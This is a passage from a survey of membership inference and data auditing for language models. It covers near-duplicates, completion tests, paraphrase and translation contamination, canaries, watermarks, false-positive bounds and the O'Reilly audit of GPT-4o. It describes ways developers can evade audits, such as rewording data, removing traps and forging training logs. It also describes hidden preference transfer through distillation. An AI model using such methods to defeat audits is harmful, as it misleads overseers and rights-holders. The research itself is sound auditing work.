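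Membership is also a matter of degree. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, used a public index to count how often exact sentences occur in the training data of OLMo 2 and Pythia. One sentence from the middle of *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in OLMo 2's data and about ten times in Pythia's. But a search for a 140-word paragraph typically found nothing, even though both collections certainly contain many copies of the novels in the study. The copies differ in line breaks, punctuation and quotation marks, and a single difference anywhere in the paragraph prevents an exact match. If membership requires an exact match, a paragraph can count as a non-member even when the model was trained on many copies of the novel.

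Near-duplicates matter because models learn from them almost as they do from exact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, planted 100-token sequences in books, fine-tuned a model on the books, and tested whether an attack could tell the planted sequences from fresh ones. The attack's AUC was 0.90 with ten identical copies of each sequence, 0.87 with one original and nine copies that each had four tokens replaced, and 0.59 with the original alone. A definition of membership that counts only exact copies would treat the last two cases as the same, since the original sequence occurs once in both.

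### Changing one token

Duan and colleagues also tested how attacks respond to slightly edited members. They took Wikipedia articles and research papers from the training data and replaced 1, 10 or 25 tokens in each with random ones. They applied thresholds that 1%, 5% or 10% of true non-members pass. With one token replaced, no edited text passed any threshold under the plain loss attack, and fewer than 1% passed the loosest threshold under the reference attack. The attacks therefore classified nearly all the edited training texts as non-members, a higher share than for texts the model had never processed.

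Replacing 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning did less damage to detection. At the loosest threshold, about 2% of these texts passed as training data under the loss attack, and 4% to 8% under the reference attack. Duan and colleagues object that such texts can reveal as much as the originals. For example, a confidential note reading "Product launch in Q2, 2025" is just as revealing when reworded as "Q2 2025 release".

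Few of the unedited texts would have passed either, because these attacks barely beat chance on matched data. Only slightly more than 10% of true members would have passed the loosest threshold. The result also doesn't show that the model had memorized the exact wording, because a random token is improbable in any text. Nik Khah's study better separates memorization from how well a word fits. It swapped one word for a near-synonym in 92 sentences from novels. The original had the lower loss in at least 92% of pairs, but the gap was about the same, within the margin of error, whether the original had appeared once or a hundred times. The gap therefore mostly reflected how well the author's word fitted the sentence. It looked partly like memory only for famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies.

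The developer's copy of a text may differ slightly from the auditor's. A scanning error or a different edition could be enough to make a test miss a text that was in the training data, and the auditor cannot see which version the developer used.

### Completing a text that is not in the data

Auditors also use a *completion test*, in which they give the model the opening of a text and check whether it writes the rest word for word. A long, exact completion seems like strong evidence of membership. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, examined what it proves. They used a common type of definition, under which a text is a member if it shares at least one run of n tokens with any training text. Their experiment had four steps:

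1. Train a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages.
2. Find 50-token training passages that the model can finish exactly when given the first 25 tokens. There were about 150,000.
3. Delete every stretch of the training data that shares a run of n tokens with one of those passages.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the remaining data and repeat the completion test.

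When the researchers deleted only exact 50-token matches, the new model still completed about 40% of the passages. Deleting everything that shared even a five-token run with a passage reduced this to about 1%, but also removed nearly a third of the training data.

Most of the surviving completions have ordinary explanations. Many passages came from templates, such as a genealogy site that prints the same paragraph for thousands of surnames. If the paragraph for one surname is deleted, the model can still complete it from the others, because the opening supplies the name. Other passages continued an obvious pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals, and these made up a larger share of the survivors under the stricter filters. The researchers searched the original data for neighbours of a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-duplicates of every one. They found no completion that was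 neither close to a training text nor a predictable pattern. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment while retraining the smallest OLMo 2 model, which completed 74.4% of their sequences without having processed them verbatim.

Liu and colleagues then produced the effect on purpose by fine-tuning models on many garbled versions of a recent text. None of these versions shared a run of n tokens with the original, but the models learned to reproduce it. Larger models did this more easily. A dishonest developer could therefore train a model to reproduce a benchmark and still pass an overlap check.

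Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, reply that this work mislabels near-duplicates as non-members. On their definition, a passage s is a member if the training data contains any passage of the same length within a chosen distance ε of s:

membership_ε(s) = 1 if some training passage y has d(y, s) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

The distance d might be the number of token changes needed to turn one passage into the other. Setting ε to 0 gives exact membership. With a larger ε, many of Liu and colleagues' surviving passages count as members, and the model's ability to complete them is ordinary evidence of memorization if it completes comparable non-members far less readily.

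The two groups mostly disagree about what to call these passages. Cooper and colleagues are right that completing a near-duplicate doesn't discredit completion tests in general. But their definition requires a choice of ε, just as the older one requires a choice of n, and a poor choice makes either definition useless. With n set to seven words, for example, most held-out Wikipedia articles would probably count as members, given the overlap that Duan and colleagues measured. Both definitions also compare wording, so neither would count a translation of a training document as a member.

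### When the developer rewrites the text

A developer who expects an audit can reword texts before training on them. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (Ertan, Böge and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting dispute as a game with three players. The prosecutor presents a text, queries the model and claims that the developer trained on the text. The accused is the developer, who may have altered the training data in any way that preserves its meaning. The judge decides without seeing the training data, usually by checking whether an attack's score passes a fixed threshold. Ertan and colleagues argue that the evidence is reliable only if the score stays nearly the same when the text is replaced by one with the same meaning.

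To test this, they fine-tuned copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on texts from five of Duan and colleagues' matched sets. They trained some copies on the original texts and others on paraphrases written by language models. They then ran eight attacks, always querying with the original wording.

| Training text | Average AUC across the five sources | True-positive rate at 1% false positives |
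|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.66–0.69 | 4–6% |
| Rewritten | 0.56–0.60 | 2–3% |
| Rewritten, with names, numbers and dates removed | 0.52–0.55 | 1–2% |

These figures are for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. With full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, the attacks still had AUCs of 0.7 to 0.8 after rewriting. Rewriting therefore weakens the signal but does not reliably erase it. The test also made membership easier to detect than it would be in pre-training, because the models went through a small dataset three times instead of about once.

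Ertan and colleagues report that rewriting the text did not make training less useful. Language models acting as judges gave an average score of 52.8 to models trained on rewritten text and 49.5 to models trained on the originals. But the model with no fine-tuning scored 47.8, so this measure is too insensitive to show how much of the content each model retained.

Whether the attacks failed here depends on the definition of membership. If only exact wording counts, the originals were not in the fine-tuning data and a low score is correct, but if meaning counts, the attacks missed texts whose content the developer had used. Ertan and colleagues take the second view, arguing that copyright protects expression and not only exact copies. This supports counting close paraphrases, but gives weaker support for counting rewrites that keep only the facts, which copyright does not protect.

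### Content from other texts and other models

Definitions based on meaning have to specify how similar two texts must be. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training example a *semantic duplicate* of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question, whatever the wording. They searched a sample of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all of its post-training data. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition problems.

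Even this definition misses some of the benefit of training on test material. When the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. The other half had no duplicates in the fine-tuning data, so checking whether each question was in the data would not explain why the model improved on it.

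Inheritance is even harder to define, because the developer's data may not contain the relevant text in any form. Developers often use *distillation*, training one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher). In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) instructed a teacher to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase unrelated text. Students trained on the paraphrases became up to 19 percentage points more likely to prefer that animal, even when the text expressed dislike of it. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that knowledge of a benchmark can pass to a student in a similar way, even through strings of numbers. How often this happens in ordinary training is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes such hidden transfer to the fine-tuning method. A teacher can also pass on a benchmark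 more simply, by writing out its questions or answers.

### One question under each definition

Suppose an English benchmark includes this question: "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many does she sell in all?" The training data has no English copy, but it has a forum thread where someone posted a Portuguese translation and someone else replied with the working and the answer, 36.

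| Definition | Did the developer train on the question? |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | No |
| A shared run of eight words | No, because the versions share little except the number 12 |
| Wording within a few edits | No, because translation changes nearly every word |
| Same task in any wording | Yes |
| The data contains what is needed to answer | Yes, but an ordinary arithmetic textbook would also count |
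| Inherited from another model | No, but a student of this model might inherit it |

Training on a translated benchmark can raise a model's score on the original. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024), Yao, Zhuang and colleagues deliberately overtrained models on translated test sets. This raised the models' scores on the original tests and escaped detection methods based on text overlap. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) describes a similar experiment with Arabic. All four models tested did better on the English version of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, after training on Arabic benchmark data. An auditor who measured such a model's loss on the English questions would be testing wording that the model had never processed.

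### Which definition an audit needs

For a benchmark audit, exact copies, near-duplicates, paraphrases and translations of test items should all count, because any of them can inflate the score. Answers inherited from a teacher model should count too. General facts from other texts should not count, because learning them is part of the ability most benchmarks are meant to measure.

For secrets, the right definition of membership depends on the kind of secret. A password with one wrong character is useless, so only the exact string matters. A diagnosis is just as private if the model finds it in a paraphrase, pieces it together from several texts, or learns it from a teacher model's output.

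Exact membership matters least for dangerous material. A model that learned a hazardous procedure from paraphrases, scattered papers or another model is as dangerous as one trained on a particular manual. Exact membership matters mainly if a rule bans specific documents or the developer promised to remove them.

The case for keeping exact membership is that people can agree on it, because anyone with the training data can check by searching, without choosing a similarity threshold. Researchers also need known members and non-members to measure an attack's error rates. Exact membership suits many legal questions too, such as whether a company used a particular file without a licence or failed to honour a request to delete it. Company records can answer these directly. Ertan and colleagues note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 copyright case over training on books, the court relied on documents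 and the company's admissions, with no technical analysis of the model's behaviour.

The case for replacing exact membership is that it can depend on a line break, is easy for a developer to evade, and often has little to do with the harm. Duan and colleagues suggest defining membership by closeness in meaning instead. That would count the Portuguese post, but showing that a text was absent would be much harder. An auditor would have to rule out every rewording and translation, and would need comparison texts whose content did not appear in the training data in any form, which may not exist for common knowledge.

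No single definition suits all three audits, so auditors should state which definition they used when they report a finding. A developer could truthfully report that no benchmark question appears in the training data, and a buyer could still be wrong to conclude that the training data had not inflated the score.

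## Why an outsider usually cannot bound the false-positive rate

Before believing an attack that flags a text as training data, a judge or regulator will want to know how often the attack flags texts that the model did not train on. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that for a commercial model, nobody outside the company can find this out. The paper applies this argument to future attacks too, since a more accurate attack would still have an unknown error rate.

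### The argument step by step

The argument has four steps:

1. To prove to a third party that a developer trained on a text, the accuser must show that the test would rarely give the same result if the developer had not.
2. How rarely depends on how the model would have behaved if the developer had trained it without that text.
3. An outsider can't observe that alternative model and can't train it either. The training data is secret, the training procedure often is too, and training a large model costs too much.
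4. The outsider therefore can't put a limit on the false-positive rate, so the test result proves nothing to a third party.

"Trained without the text" could describe a model trained on almost anything, so Zhang and colleagues make it precise with an imaginary coin toss. The developer has collected a dataset D that includes the text x. On heads, the developer trains on all of D. On tails, the developer removes x and trains on what is left, D₀. The *null hypothesis* is that the coin landed tails. An attack computes a score T(f, x) for the model f, such as the loss, and flags x if the score falls in some chosen range S. Its false-positive rate is:

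FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is a model trained on D₀

In this formula, the text x is fixed and the randomness comes from training. If the developer trained on D₀ many times with different random seeds, the score of x would vary from run to run. The distribution of those scores is the null distribution, and the false-positive rate is the share of it that falls in S. LiRA trains dozens of models to estimate this distribution, but an auditor of a commercial model has only one model and doesn't know whether x was in its training data.

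Most published false-positive rates measure the share of other non-members that an attack flags on one model, not the chance that it would flag a particular example x if the model had been trained without x. Zhang and colleagues show with an invented example that the two can differ. Suppose a model trained without x has a loss on x of either 0 or 1, with equal chances, and a loss of 1 on every other non-member. An attack that flags any loss below 0.5 will wrongly flag x half the time, but an auditor who checks the attack on other non-members will find no false positives.

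This kind of bad luck may be rare, since hardly any non-members had unstable verdicts when Hayes and colleagues retrained their model. A more common problem is that the non-members an auditor can find differ systematically from the text in question.

### A case where the alternative model exists

The third step of the argument does not hold for every model. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for OLMo 2 and the order in which the model processed it, so an outsider with enough computing power can repeat a stage of training with small changes. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did this for the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of the 1-billion-parameter model. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and predictability, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin toss, into the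 training data. Their alternative model was the institute's released model, which had trained on the same data without the insertions.

For documents that were new to the model and inserted once, the effect was clear on average, and the inserted document's probability rose more than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs. But with the alternative model as the reference, the attack's AUC was only 0.767, and it caught 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of text raised the share caught to 16.5% overall, with 52% for short Stack Exchange posts and 5.5% for research papers. An auditor who knows the null distribution can set the false-positive rate but may still miss nearly every member.

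The experiment also showed that an assumed null distribution can badly mislead an auditor. About 90% of the inserted text came from research papers on arXiv, and training on it raised the probability the model assigned to other arXiv papers too. Papers that neither model had trained on gained 0.042 in average log-probability per token, while a paper's own inclusion added only 0.023. An auditor who compared the two models without matched non-members would mostly be detecting that the developer had trained on similar papers.

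Banaei and colleagues also divided each document's score by its estimated margin of error to put it in standard units. Among non-members, 48% of scores exceeded 2.33, compared with the 1% expected if the scores followed a standard bell curve.

Some of the difficulty comes from the experiment's design. The alternative model lacked all the inserted documents, so much of the variation between documents may reflect the insertion as a whole. Detection might be better if only one were missing.

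The reference model has to share the target's training data, but the order can differ. A second official run, with the same data in a different random order, gave an AUC of 0.745, almost as good as the exact twin. The checkpoint from just before mid-training, which lacked that stage's data, gave only 0.603. An outsider does not have the rest of a commercial model's training data.

### Substitutes for the missing model

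Without the alternative model, researchers have tried to estimate the false-positive rate from texts that the developer could not have trained on. The simplest choice is texts published after the training cut-off, but these introduce the same distribution shift that made the WikiMIA results misleading.

Choosing texts from just before and just after the cut-off reduces those differences. Meeus's team proposed this for OpenLLaMA, an open model with a February 2023 cut-off, using arXiv papers from the months on either side. Zhang and colleagues object that the method can only support claims about texts from shortly before the cut-off. It also relies on the developer's stated date, which may be wrong. OpenAI, for example, has acknowledged that its training data may include some material from after the official cut-off, so some supposed non-members may be members.

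The method may also have very little power. A cut-off of February 2023 means only that the latest training data comes from that month. If the developer last downloaded arXiv in 2022, none of the February papers are members, even though the model trained on thousands of earlier ones. The texts a model memorizes best also tend to be old, because other sites have had time to copy them.

An auditor can also compare a published text with its unpublished drafts, which share its date, topic and author. Dataset inference, a method for testing whole datasets, uses this comparison. If the model assigns the published version a much higher probability than the drafts, the developer presumably trained on it. But a final version is usually more polished than a draft, and a model may assign polished prose a higher probability whether or not it has trained on it.

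A deeper problem is that publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random from a list, and that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". Suppose a developer then removes every excerpt of the books from its training data. The model will still assign a far higher probability to "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" than to "Leo Osborne and the Philosopher's Stone", because it was trained on encyclopedia articles, reviews and fan fiction about Harry Potter. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the books.

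To get the right false-positive rate, the auditor would have to replace Harry Potter with Leo Osborne everywhere on the web, including in everything the books inspired, and then retrain the model. The same problem affects some evidence in real disputes. Authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but a model might learn to do that from a book's Wikipedia page.

An auditor could also use an error rate measured on a model whose training data is known. *Hubble* (2025) provides models with book passages, personal information and test questions inserted into their training data at random and at different frequencies. Researchers can measure an attack's errors on these models accurately. But the error rates apply to those models and texts, and could be very different for a commercial model with different training data.

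### A bound that needs no retraining

The false-positive rate is easy to bound if chance decided which text got published. Suppose that a publisher draws a string x at random from a set X, with every string equally likely, and adds it to an article. Later, an auditor computes a model's loss on every string in X and ranks them from lowest to highest. The auditor concludes that the model trained on x if x is among the top k. Then:

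FPR ≤ k / |X|

Here |X| is the number of strings in the set. Any model that did not train on x ranks the strings of X in some order, and at most k of them can be in the top k. If the draw of x had no influence on the model, x is equally likely to be any string in the set, so its chance of being in the top k is at most k/|X|. This holds for every such model, whatever its ranking, so the auditor doesn't need to know which model the developer would have trained.

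Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number, such as 456-844-200, to each article. There are a billion possible numbers. If the model's loss is lowest on the true number, the chance of a false positive is at most one in a billion. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the true number's loss has to be among the 10 million lowest.

Computing a billion losses takes a lot of compute, so an auditor would normally use a sample. If the model never trained on the true number, the chance that this number has a lower loss than 999 others drawn at random is at most 1 in 1,000. The auditor must also be able to show that the publisher drew the number at random before the model was trained. Otherwise a dishonest accuser could pick a number that already has a low loss under the model.

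The draw must also have no effect on the rest of the training data. The name Harry Potter fails this condition because people wrote about it. A meaningless number in the page's code probably meets the condition, because few people will notice the number and nobody has a reason to discuss it.

The bound applies to any way of ranking the candidates, not just by loss, and some of these ways work with text-only access. For example, an auditor could list 100 candidate strings in random order and ask the model which one appeared in the article. A model that had not trained on the true string would pick it at most 1% of the time on average. This test would be sound but might have very little power, because the model must have memorized the string well enough to pick it when asked.

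### Canaries, traps and watermarks

A *canary* is a random string planted in a document so that someone can later test whether a model was trained on it. A *copyright trap* is similar, and is named after the fictitious streets that mapmakers used to add to catch copiers. A *data watermark* spreads the random choice over many documents or through the wording itself. For all three, the main practical question is how many times the model has to process the planted text before a test can detect it.

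For copyright traps in a small model, the answer is very often. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted artificial sentences in public-domain books and included the books in the training data of CroissantLLM. This model has 1.3 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 3 trillion tokens. Each trapped book contained one trap, repeated up to 1,000 times, and the model processed the traps twice. The best attack, which compared the model's loss with that of a reference model, had these AUCs:

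| Length of trap | 10 repeats | 100 repeats | 1,000 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Unusual wording made the traps easier to detect. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable sentences to about 0.8 for the least predictable. But few authors would accept 1,000 copies of a strange sentence in a book. The method suits websites better, because a publisher can hide the trap in the page's code. Meeus and colleagues checked that a web crawler like those used to build public training data would collect such hidden text.

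An AUC of 0.748 also does not prove membership. Zhang and colleagues point out that the study did not bound the false-positive rate because it used no ranking test, although a publisher who drew traps at random could add one.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, designed their test around the random draw. The publisher adds the same random string to many documents and records it. The auditor compares the model's loss on that string with its losses on other random strings of the same length. Those losses form the null distribution, which the auditor can compute on the finished model.

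In experiments with small models, adding the same string to more documents lowered the model's loss on it, but the effect levelled off after about 200 documents. Longer strings were easier to detect because their average loss varies less by chance. Detection was harder with a larger training set and easier with a larger model.

Wei and colleagues tested a full-size open model, BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, using hashes from Stack Exchange that were already in its training data. A *hash* is a string of random-looking characters that a program computes from a file, and programmers often post hashes online. The team estimated that detection becomes reliable, at a false-positive rate of around 5%, once a hash has occurred about 90 times. Some 128-character hashes stood out by more than ten standard deviations after as few as 12 occurrences, while shorter ones needed more than 100.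 Repeats within a page seemed to help detection less than repeats across pages.

Whole documents may need fewer copies to be detected. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Banaei and colleagues detected 14% of research papers inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These figures are rough because each comes from about 100 pairs. The researchers also had the exact alternative model and a much shorter training run than CroissantLLM's, which probably explains much of the difference from the trap results.

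A publisher can also put the random choice in the text itself. Wei and colleagues replaced ordinary letters with lookalike characters from other alphabets, using a secret random pattern for each word. This changes the tokens the model processes. In their tests, the method worked about as well as a 20-character random string, though it weakened when several publishers used it at once.

Another kind of watermark uses a language model to write or rewrite the text, with a secret key that makes some words slightly more common. A model trained on such text picks up the same bias. Zhang and colleagues say that a test can detect this when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. That may be realistic for a small fine-tuning dataset, but 5% of Llama 3's training data would be 750 billion tokens, far more than one publisher could supply.

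All these methods have to be in place before the developer collects the data, so they can't help with texts that are already online. The partial exception is text that already contains random strings. In *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) used hashes, shortened web links and cryptocurrency addresses as ready-made canaries. For each real string, they generated 127 others in the same format and checked where the real one ranked among them.

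A single string was weak evidence. On the largest Pythia model, the plain loss attack separated real from generated strings with an AUC of 0.72 for GitHub code and 0.50 for Stack Exchange. But a test that pooled 100 strings from each collection identified every training collection it was tried on, across three Pythia models and one OLMo model. It gave no false positives in seven tests on held-out data, but seven is too few to demonstrate a low false-positive rate. The better reason to expect a low rate is that the real and generated strings come from the same random process.

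Bounding the false-positive rate depends on exactly imitating the process that generated the real strings. When Rossi and colleagues deliberately generated alternatives that didn't match the real strings, for example in their use of capital letters, the test produced false positives. If a hash appears on several websites, a positive result shows that the model trained on the hash but not which page it came from.

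Developers can also remove planted text. Many delete duplicate documents from their training data, which leaves most traps in place, but some also delete repeated passages within documents, which would remove exact copies of a trap. Shilov and colleagues propose traps that vary slightly from copy to copy. These survive even aggressive removal of repeated passages, but they concede that an informed and motivated developer could target and remove them. Such a developer could do the same to look-alike letters and hidden strings. Removing a canary doesn't cause false positives, but it means an auditor who fails to detect one can't conclude that the developer left the document out.

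Later training stages seem to be a smaller problem. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the full OLMo 2 post-training recipe and found that 89% of the average effect of including a document remained. Access is a bigger obstacle, because Wei and colleagues' test requires the loss on a supplied string, which the main commercial interfaces no longer provide.

### The O'Reilly audit of GPT-4o

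Few audits of commercial models have controls as careful as those in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025), which tested whether OpenAI had trained on books from O'Reilly Media. The technical publisher had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. Parts of each book are free to read online and the rest is behind a paywall. Tim O'Reilly, one of the researchers, is the publisher's chief executive, and the O'Reilly Foundation provided some of the funding.

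The audit used a method called *DE-COP* (2024), which turns membership inference into a multiple-choice quiz. It worked as follows:

1. Split 34 books into 13,962 paragraphs of about 120 words each.
2. Have another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write three paraphrases of each paragraph.
3. Show the original and the paraphrases to the target model and ask which one is word for word from the book. Repeat this for all 24 possible orders of the four options, in case the model favours a position such as "A".
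4. Average the share of correct answers over each book.
5. Calculate how well these averages separate books published before the model's training cut-off from books published after it.

For the paywalled text, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.96. The AUC was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model with the same cut-off, and 0.54 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The GPT-4o result is based on 24 books, 19 from before the cut-off and only five from after it. These form 95 pairs of an older and a newer book, and an AUC of 0.82 means that the older book had the higher average in about 78 of them.

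Rosenblat and colleagues then tried to estimate how often such a result would occur by chance. They shuffled the "before" and "after" labels among the books 5,000 times, and 1.4% of the shuffles gave an AUC of at least 0.82. The 1.4% is the chance of such a result if a book's publication date has no connection with GPT-4o's score, whereas a false-positive rate is the chance of such a result if GPT-4o was not trained on the books. Training on the older books would create a connection, but so might anything else that comes with age. For instance, reviewers and readers have had longer to quote an older book, and GPT-4o may have learned more about its subject from other sources. Ruling these out would require quizzing a GPT-4o trained without the books, which only OpenAI could produce.

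The researchers anticipated some of this. All four options cover the same content, so a new product name in a recent book appears in every option and can't reveal which one is the original. This makes the quiz less sensitive to dates than a plain loss attack. They also argue that if dates explained the result, GPT-4o mini should have shown the same pattern. But GPT-4o mini was worse at the task in general, picking the original only 57% of the time on books published after the cut-off, compared with 78% for GPT-4o. It might therefore have missed a subtle difference between old and new books, whatever the cause.

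They also repeated the analysis with false cut-off dates. Dates before the real cut-off gave AUCs between 0.53 and 0.58 for single paragraphs, compared with 0.635 for the real one, which supports their interpretation. Some dates *after* the real cut-off gave even higher AUCs. The researchers looked for the reason and found that parts of two of the five "unseen" books had been on O'Reilly's platform as early drafts before the cut-off. If OpenAI had trained on those drafts, the audit would have understated the difference, and leaving out one of the two books did raise the AUC for all text from 0.79 to 0.86. But excluding both leaves three books that the researchers could be fairly sure GPT-4o had not trained on.

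The audit is evidence that GPT-4o trained on text from these books, but it doesn't prove it by Zhang and colleagues' standard. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI got past the paywall, because excerpts may have reached the model through quotations or users' own queries, as Rosenblat and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-4o recognized paywalled text better than free text overall, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared passages on either side of where the free preview ends.

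The quiz would have been much more conclusive if O'Reilly had prepared four versions of each paragraph and published one at random. A model that had never processed the published version, or anything based on it, would then pick it 25% of the time on average. With a human original and three machine paraphrases, nobody knows what the rate should be for a model that has not trained on the book. The 78% rate for later books shows that it can be far above 25%. The researchers expect the paragraph-level difference to become undetectable once models recognize unfamiliar originals more than about 96% of the time.

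### How a developer can answer a claim

An accused developer can challenge the claimed error rate by showing that the test also flags similar texts the developer never used. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, a threshold meant to exclude 99% of non-members would have wrongly flagged nearly half of them.

The developer might even be able to deny a correct claim. Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, developed what they call a *proof of repudiation*, which is evidence that the developer could have produced the same model without the disputed item. It uses the fact that a model learns from small batches of data, each of which changes the weights a little:

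1. The developer keeps a log of every batch and of the weights after each update.
2. Where a batch contains the disputed item, the developer searches the rest of the data for a substitute batch that would have changed the weights in almost the same way.
3. The developer puts the substitutes in the log, which now describes a training run without the item.
4. An outside checker repeats each update in the log and accepts it if the resulting weights are close enough to the recorded ones.

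Kong and colleagues produced valid logs for at least 98.8% of the training items in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The method failed for unusual items, because no combination of other items has the same effect on the weights.

Such a log shows that an innocent history is possible, but not that it is likely. Ordinary training draws batches at random, whereas the developer had to search for the batches in the forged log. The experiments used small image classifiers, and a forged log for a large language model would cover trillions of tokens. A developer who offers a training log as evidence also invites the other side to ask for the rest of its records, which could settle the question without membership inference. The failures also suggest that claims about unusual texts are harder to deny, which fits the finding that unusual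 traps are easier to detect.

### Evidence short of proof

Zhang and colleagues set a demanding standard, and much useful evidence, including witness testimony, falls short of it. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show only that something is more likely than not, and a regulator may need even less to open an inquiry.

A lower standard of proof still requires some idea of the error rate. A flag should multiply the odds of membership by the attack's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. If a court starts at even odds, a flag from an attack with a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 5% raises the probability of membership to 80%. But if the false-positive rate for texts of this kind is really 20%, the probability stays at 50%, and if it is 30%, the probability falls to 40%. The court therefore needs grounds for thinking that the rate is well below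 20%, even if it doesn't know the exact rate.

Close controls can provide such grounds, though not proof. The O'Reilly audit is more persuasive than an AUC alone because the researchers also tried other paraphrasing models, false cut-off dates and a second model with the same cut-off. Combined with other evidence, such as company emails or a record of downloads, such a result could reasonably decide a civil case. Accusers can also use extraction, since a model that outputs a long, distinctive passage word for word is unlikely to do so by chance.

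Attacks are easier to justify as a screen, where a false positive only wastes some effort. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers already use membership inference this way to find memorized text. They generate many passages from a model, use an attack to pick the most promising, and then check those against the web or the training data. A regulator could likewise use an attack to decide which developers to ask for records first. Rosenblat and colleagues want to use membership inference to press developers to negotiate licences, but accept that it can't replace disclosure of the training data.

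## Testing a whole dataset instead of a single text

A *dataset-level test* pools an attack's scores on many texts to infer whether a developer trained on the collection they come from. It can be informative even if the attack barely beats chance on a single text. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on benchmark contamination, calls dataset-level testing a "different and much easier statistical problem" than judging single texts. It is easier if the auditor has truly comparable texts and the developer used enough of the collection, but both conditions often fail.

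### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that training on a text raises its score by 0.29 standard deviations on average. If the scores of texts inside and outside the training set follow bell curves of equal width, the AUC is 0.58. For a single text, this effect is small compared with the ordinary differences between texts. But the average score of 100 independent texts has a standard deviation one tenth as large, so the same effect is 2.9 standard deviations. Averaging m independent texts divides the standard deviation by √m and leaves the effect unchanged.

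Averaging also magnifies every other difference between two collections. Two collections that the model never trained on might have mean scores that differ by 0.1 standard deviations because one is written a little more formally. The AUC between them would be 0.53, a difference few people would notice. A test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would wrongly report training 72% of the time with 1,000 texts from each collection, and almost every time with 10,000 from each.

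Real differences can be far larger. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of detection methods for post-training data, compared groups of texts that the model had not trained on. Attack scores separated maths problems from general questions with an AUC of 0.95, and from coding tasks with an AUC of 0.88.

The gain from averaging also depends on the texts being independent. Twenty passages from one book share an author and a subject, so they carry less information than twenty passages from different books. If the developer trained on only a tenth of the collection, the average effect is a tenth as large as it would be with the whole collection.

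### LLM Dataset Inference

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, designed their test for copyright disputes. An author who suspects that a developer trained on a book gives an arbiter two sets of passages. The *suspect set* comes from the published book. The *validation set* comes from similar writing that the developer cannot have had, such as unpublished drafts. The arbiter, who needs the model's loss on both sets, then proceeds as follows:

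1. Split each set at random into two parts, A and B.
2. Run 52 attacks on every passage in the A parts. They include the plain loss, zlib and Min-K%, and many are close variants of one another.
3. Fit a linear regression that weights the 52 scores so as to tell suspect passages from validation passages as well as possible.
4. Apply those weights to the B parts, which gives each passage a single number.
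5. Use a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages, to check whether the suspect passages in B differ from the validation passages in the direction that the regression learned.

The method uses a regression because no single attack worked on every kind of text. The arbiter needs separate B parts because a regression with 52 inputs will always find some difference in the passages it was fitted to, and only a real difference should reappear in new passages.

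The t-test produces a *p-value*, the chance of a difference at least this large if the model had not trained on the suspect set. Maini and colleagues count a p-value below 0.1 as a detection. On the largest Pythia model, with 1,000 passages per set, they detected training on all 20 parts of the Pile they tested, mostly with p-values below 0.001. For more than half the parts, about 100 passages were enough. When they compared held-out text with other held-out text, all 20 p-values were 0.58 or higher, so there were no false positives.

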